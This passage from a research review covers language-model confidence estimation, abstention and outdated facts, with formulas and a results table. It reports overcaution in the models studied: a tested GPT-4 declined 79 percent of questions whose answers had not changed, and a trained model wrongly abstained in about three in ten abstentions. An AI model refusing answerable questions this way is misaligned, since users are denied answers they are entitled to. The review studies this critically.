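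Every question in these tests came from a dataset of answerable questions, so the study doesn't show how either signal would behave when information is missing. Low confidence might not distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones, which is why Wagner proposed separate thresholds for confidence and answerability. Guo and colleagues also didn't measure refusals. About one in five flags fell on a correct answer, so a system that declined to answer every flagged question would discard some correct answers.

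A better use of the flags is to trigger a search. The model trained to state its confidence searched on 48 percent of questions and got 41.6 percent right, compared with 28.4 percent for a system that always searched. Choosing better when to search may not explain the whole difference. On one dataset, accuracy reached 52 percent with searches on a quarter of the questions, while the baseline without search got 29 percent. Nearly every search would have had to turn a wrong answer into a right one, unless training had also improved the other answers.

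### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict, before answering, the probability that it would answer correctly, which they called P(IK). Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, used a similar method on ten small open models and examined what the models had learned. They used multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, and tested the models on different topics from those used in training.

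The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy on the test topics rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. Part of the rise may come from measuring confidence differently, since the first figure uses numbers that the models wrote and the second uses a probe trained together with the model.

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with consistency, which measures how strongly a model favors one option. For a question with *M* options, where *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities,

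$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

A model that gives 97 percent probability to one wrong option and 1 percent to each of the other three has a consistency of 0.88 and a 1 percent chance of being right. A warning triggered by low consistency would miss this error.

On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. It predicted success on many questions for which it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency, but these test problems were close to the training problems. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across 38,581 test questions, the predictions followed consistency more when a question was less like the training questions.

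On unfamiliar subjects, the models mostly predicted how settled their answer was, not whether it was true. Li and colleagues found a related limit with SuffiCE, which carried a typical success rate over from one medical dataset to another. A model's answer can be settled but wrong if the fact has changed since the cutoff, so this kind of training probably wouldn't help much with such facts.

All of the questions had answers. Yax and colleagues set no threshold for declining, so they don't report how many questions a model would refuse. The trained copies could no longer answer questions, so a developer would have to run one alongside the original model.

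### Choosing whether to answer, ask or abstain

*PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) uses questions with missing information. In one example, a worker asks, "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" The documents say that employees qualify after two years of service, but the worker hasn't said how long they have been employed, so the system should ask. If the documents contain nothing on the subject and the user couldn't supply the missing information, the system should abstain.

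Baidya first tested three document-search systems built on Mistral-7B, a small open model, without training it to choose between answering, asking and abstaining. The 900 test questions were divided equally among cases that called for each response. Baidya reports that all three systems recognized fewer than 14 percent of the cases that called for abstention, but the paper's results table gives 26 percent for the simplest system, 9 percent for one with better search, and 13.3 percent for one with explicit rules for when to answer. Better search also raised the hallucination rate from 42.7 to 51.7 percent, perhaps because more relevant passages made the evidence look sufficient.

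After training on 9,000 examples, the model recognized 58.1 percent of the cases that called for abstention, up from 13.3 percent, but the trained model was tested on a different set of 5,218 questions. The paper's summary also states that training cut hallucination to 33.8 percent, but that figure comes from the untrained system with explicit rules.

The trained model was much worse at asking for clarification (an F1 score of 33 percent) than at answering (71 percent) or abstaining (63 percent). In one set of 30 questions that called for clarification, it abstained on 15. It also chose the right action in only 26 percent of conversations with several turns, compared with 78 percent of single questions. Baidya attributes this gap to a length limit that cut off the earlier turns.

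The F1 score and recall for abstention imply a precision of about 70 percent, so about three in ten abstentions were mistakes. Baidya doesn't report how many of those questions were answerable, and the test probably understates how often the model would refuse answerable questions. Each question came with facts from a knowledge graph, a network of names and relations extracted from the documents, and the model learned to abstain when the graph had nothing relevant. But Baidya had removed 14,386 answerable questions for which the graph was empty, nearly half of the answerable questions in the collection. The model would have been most likely to refuse these.

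The inputs also included a list of missing facts. The rules for building the data always left this list empty for answerable questions, so a non-empty list meant the question was unanswerable. Users' questions wouldn't come with such a list, so the model might do worse in practice.

### Lowering confidence as facts age

Outdated facts need a different repair. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, leave the answering model unchanged and train a second, smaller model to predict how long a fact will stay true. If *c* is the original confidence, *m* the time since training and *D* the fact's lifetime, the new confidence is

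$$c_{\text{new}} = c \times P(D \ge m)$$

Suppose a model whose training data is three years old names a football club's coach with 80 percent confidence. A second model estimates a 25 percent chance that a coach keeps the job for at least three years, so the confidence falls to 0.8 × 0.25 = 20 percent. If the question were about a country's capital, which has a 99 percent chance of staying the same, the same 80 percent would fall only to 79 percent. The method doesn't account for how long the coach had already held the job when the training data ended, so even 20 percent could be too high.

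Zhang and Choi tested this on 322 questions, with models trained on answers from 2018 and graded on answers from 2021. The answers to 157 of the questions had changed. T5, an early language model, answered from memory, and DPR searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table compares the method with an equal reduction in confidence for every answer and with an ideal version given a list of the changed answers. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

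| Adjustment | T5: calibration error | T5: AUROC | DPR: calibration error | DPR: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.766 | 0.433 | 0.629 |
| Same reduction for every answer | 0.180 | 0.757 | 0.259 | 0.627 |
| Predicted lifetime | 0.131 | 0.765 | 0.235 | 0.654 |
| Known changes | 0.116 | 0.749 | 0.172 | 0.708 |

The predicted lifetimes roughly halved the calibration error, but lowering confidence in every answer equally would have produced much of that reduction, especially for DPR. The AUROC hardly changed for T5 and rose slightly for DPR. The method was therefore better at correcting overall confidence in old answers than at identifying the wrong ones.

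This test covers facts that had really changed, but not new events, for which the model has no old answer to discount. The main results don't show how many valid answers a confidence threshold would discard. Zhang and Choi do show that general caution can discard many of them. The version of GPT-4 they tested declined 95 percent of the questions whose answers had changed, but also 79 percent of those whose answers had not.

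Elbadry and colleagues' 2026 probe for changed facts addresses the same problem using a model's activations instead of a separate predictor. Both approaches are more useful if the system can look up the current answer. Zhang and Choi had T5 answer from memory unless the fact was at least 50 percent likely to have changed. In those cases, DPR searched a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. The combined system searched for 46 percent of the questions. It answered 20.5 percent of all questions correctly, compared with 17.4 percent for T5 alone and 19.6 percent when DPR searched every time.
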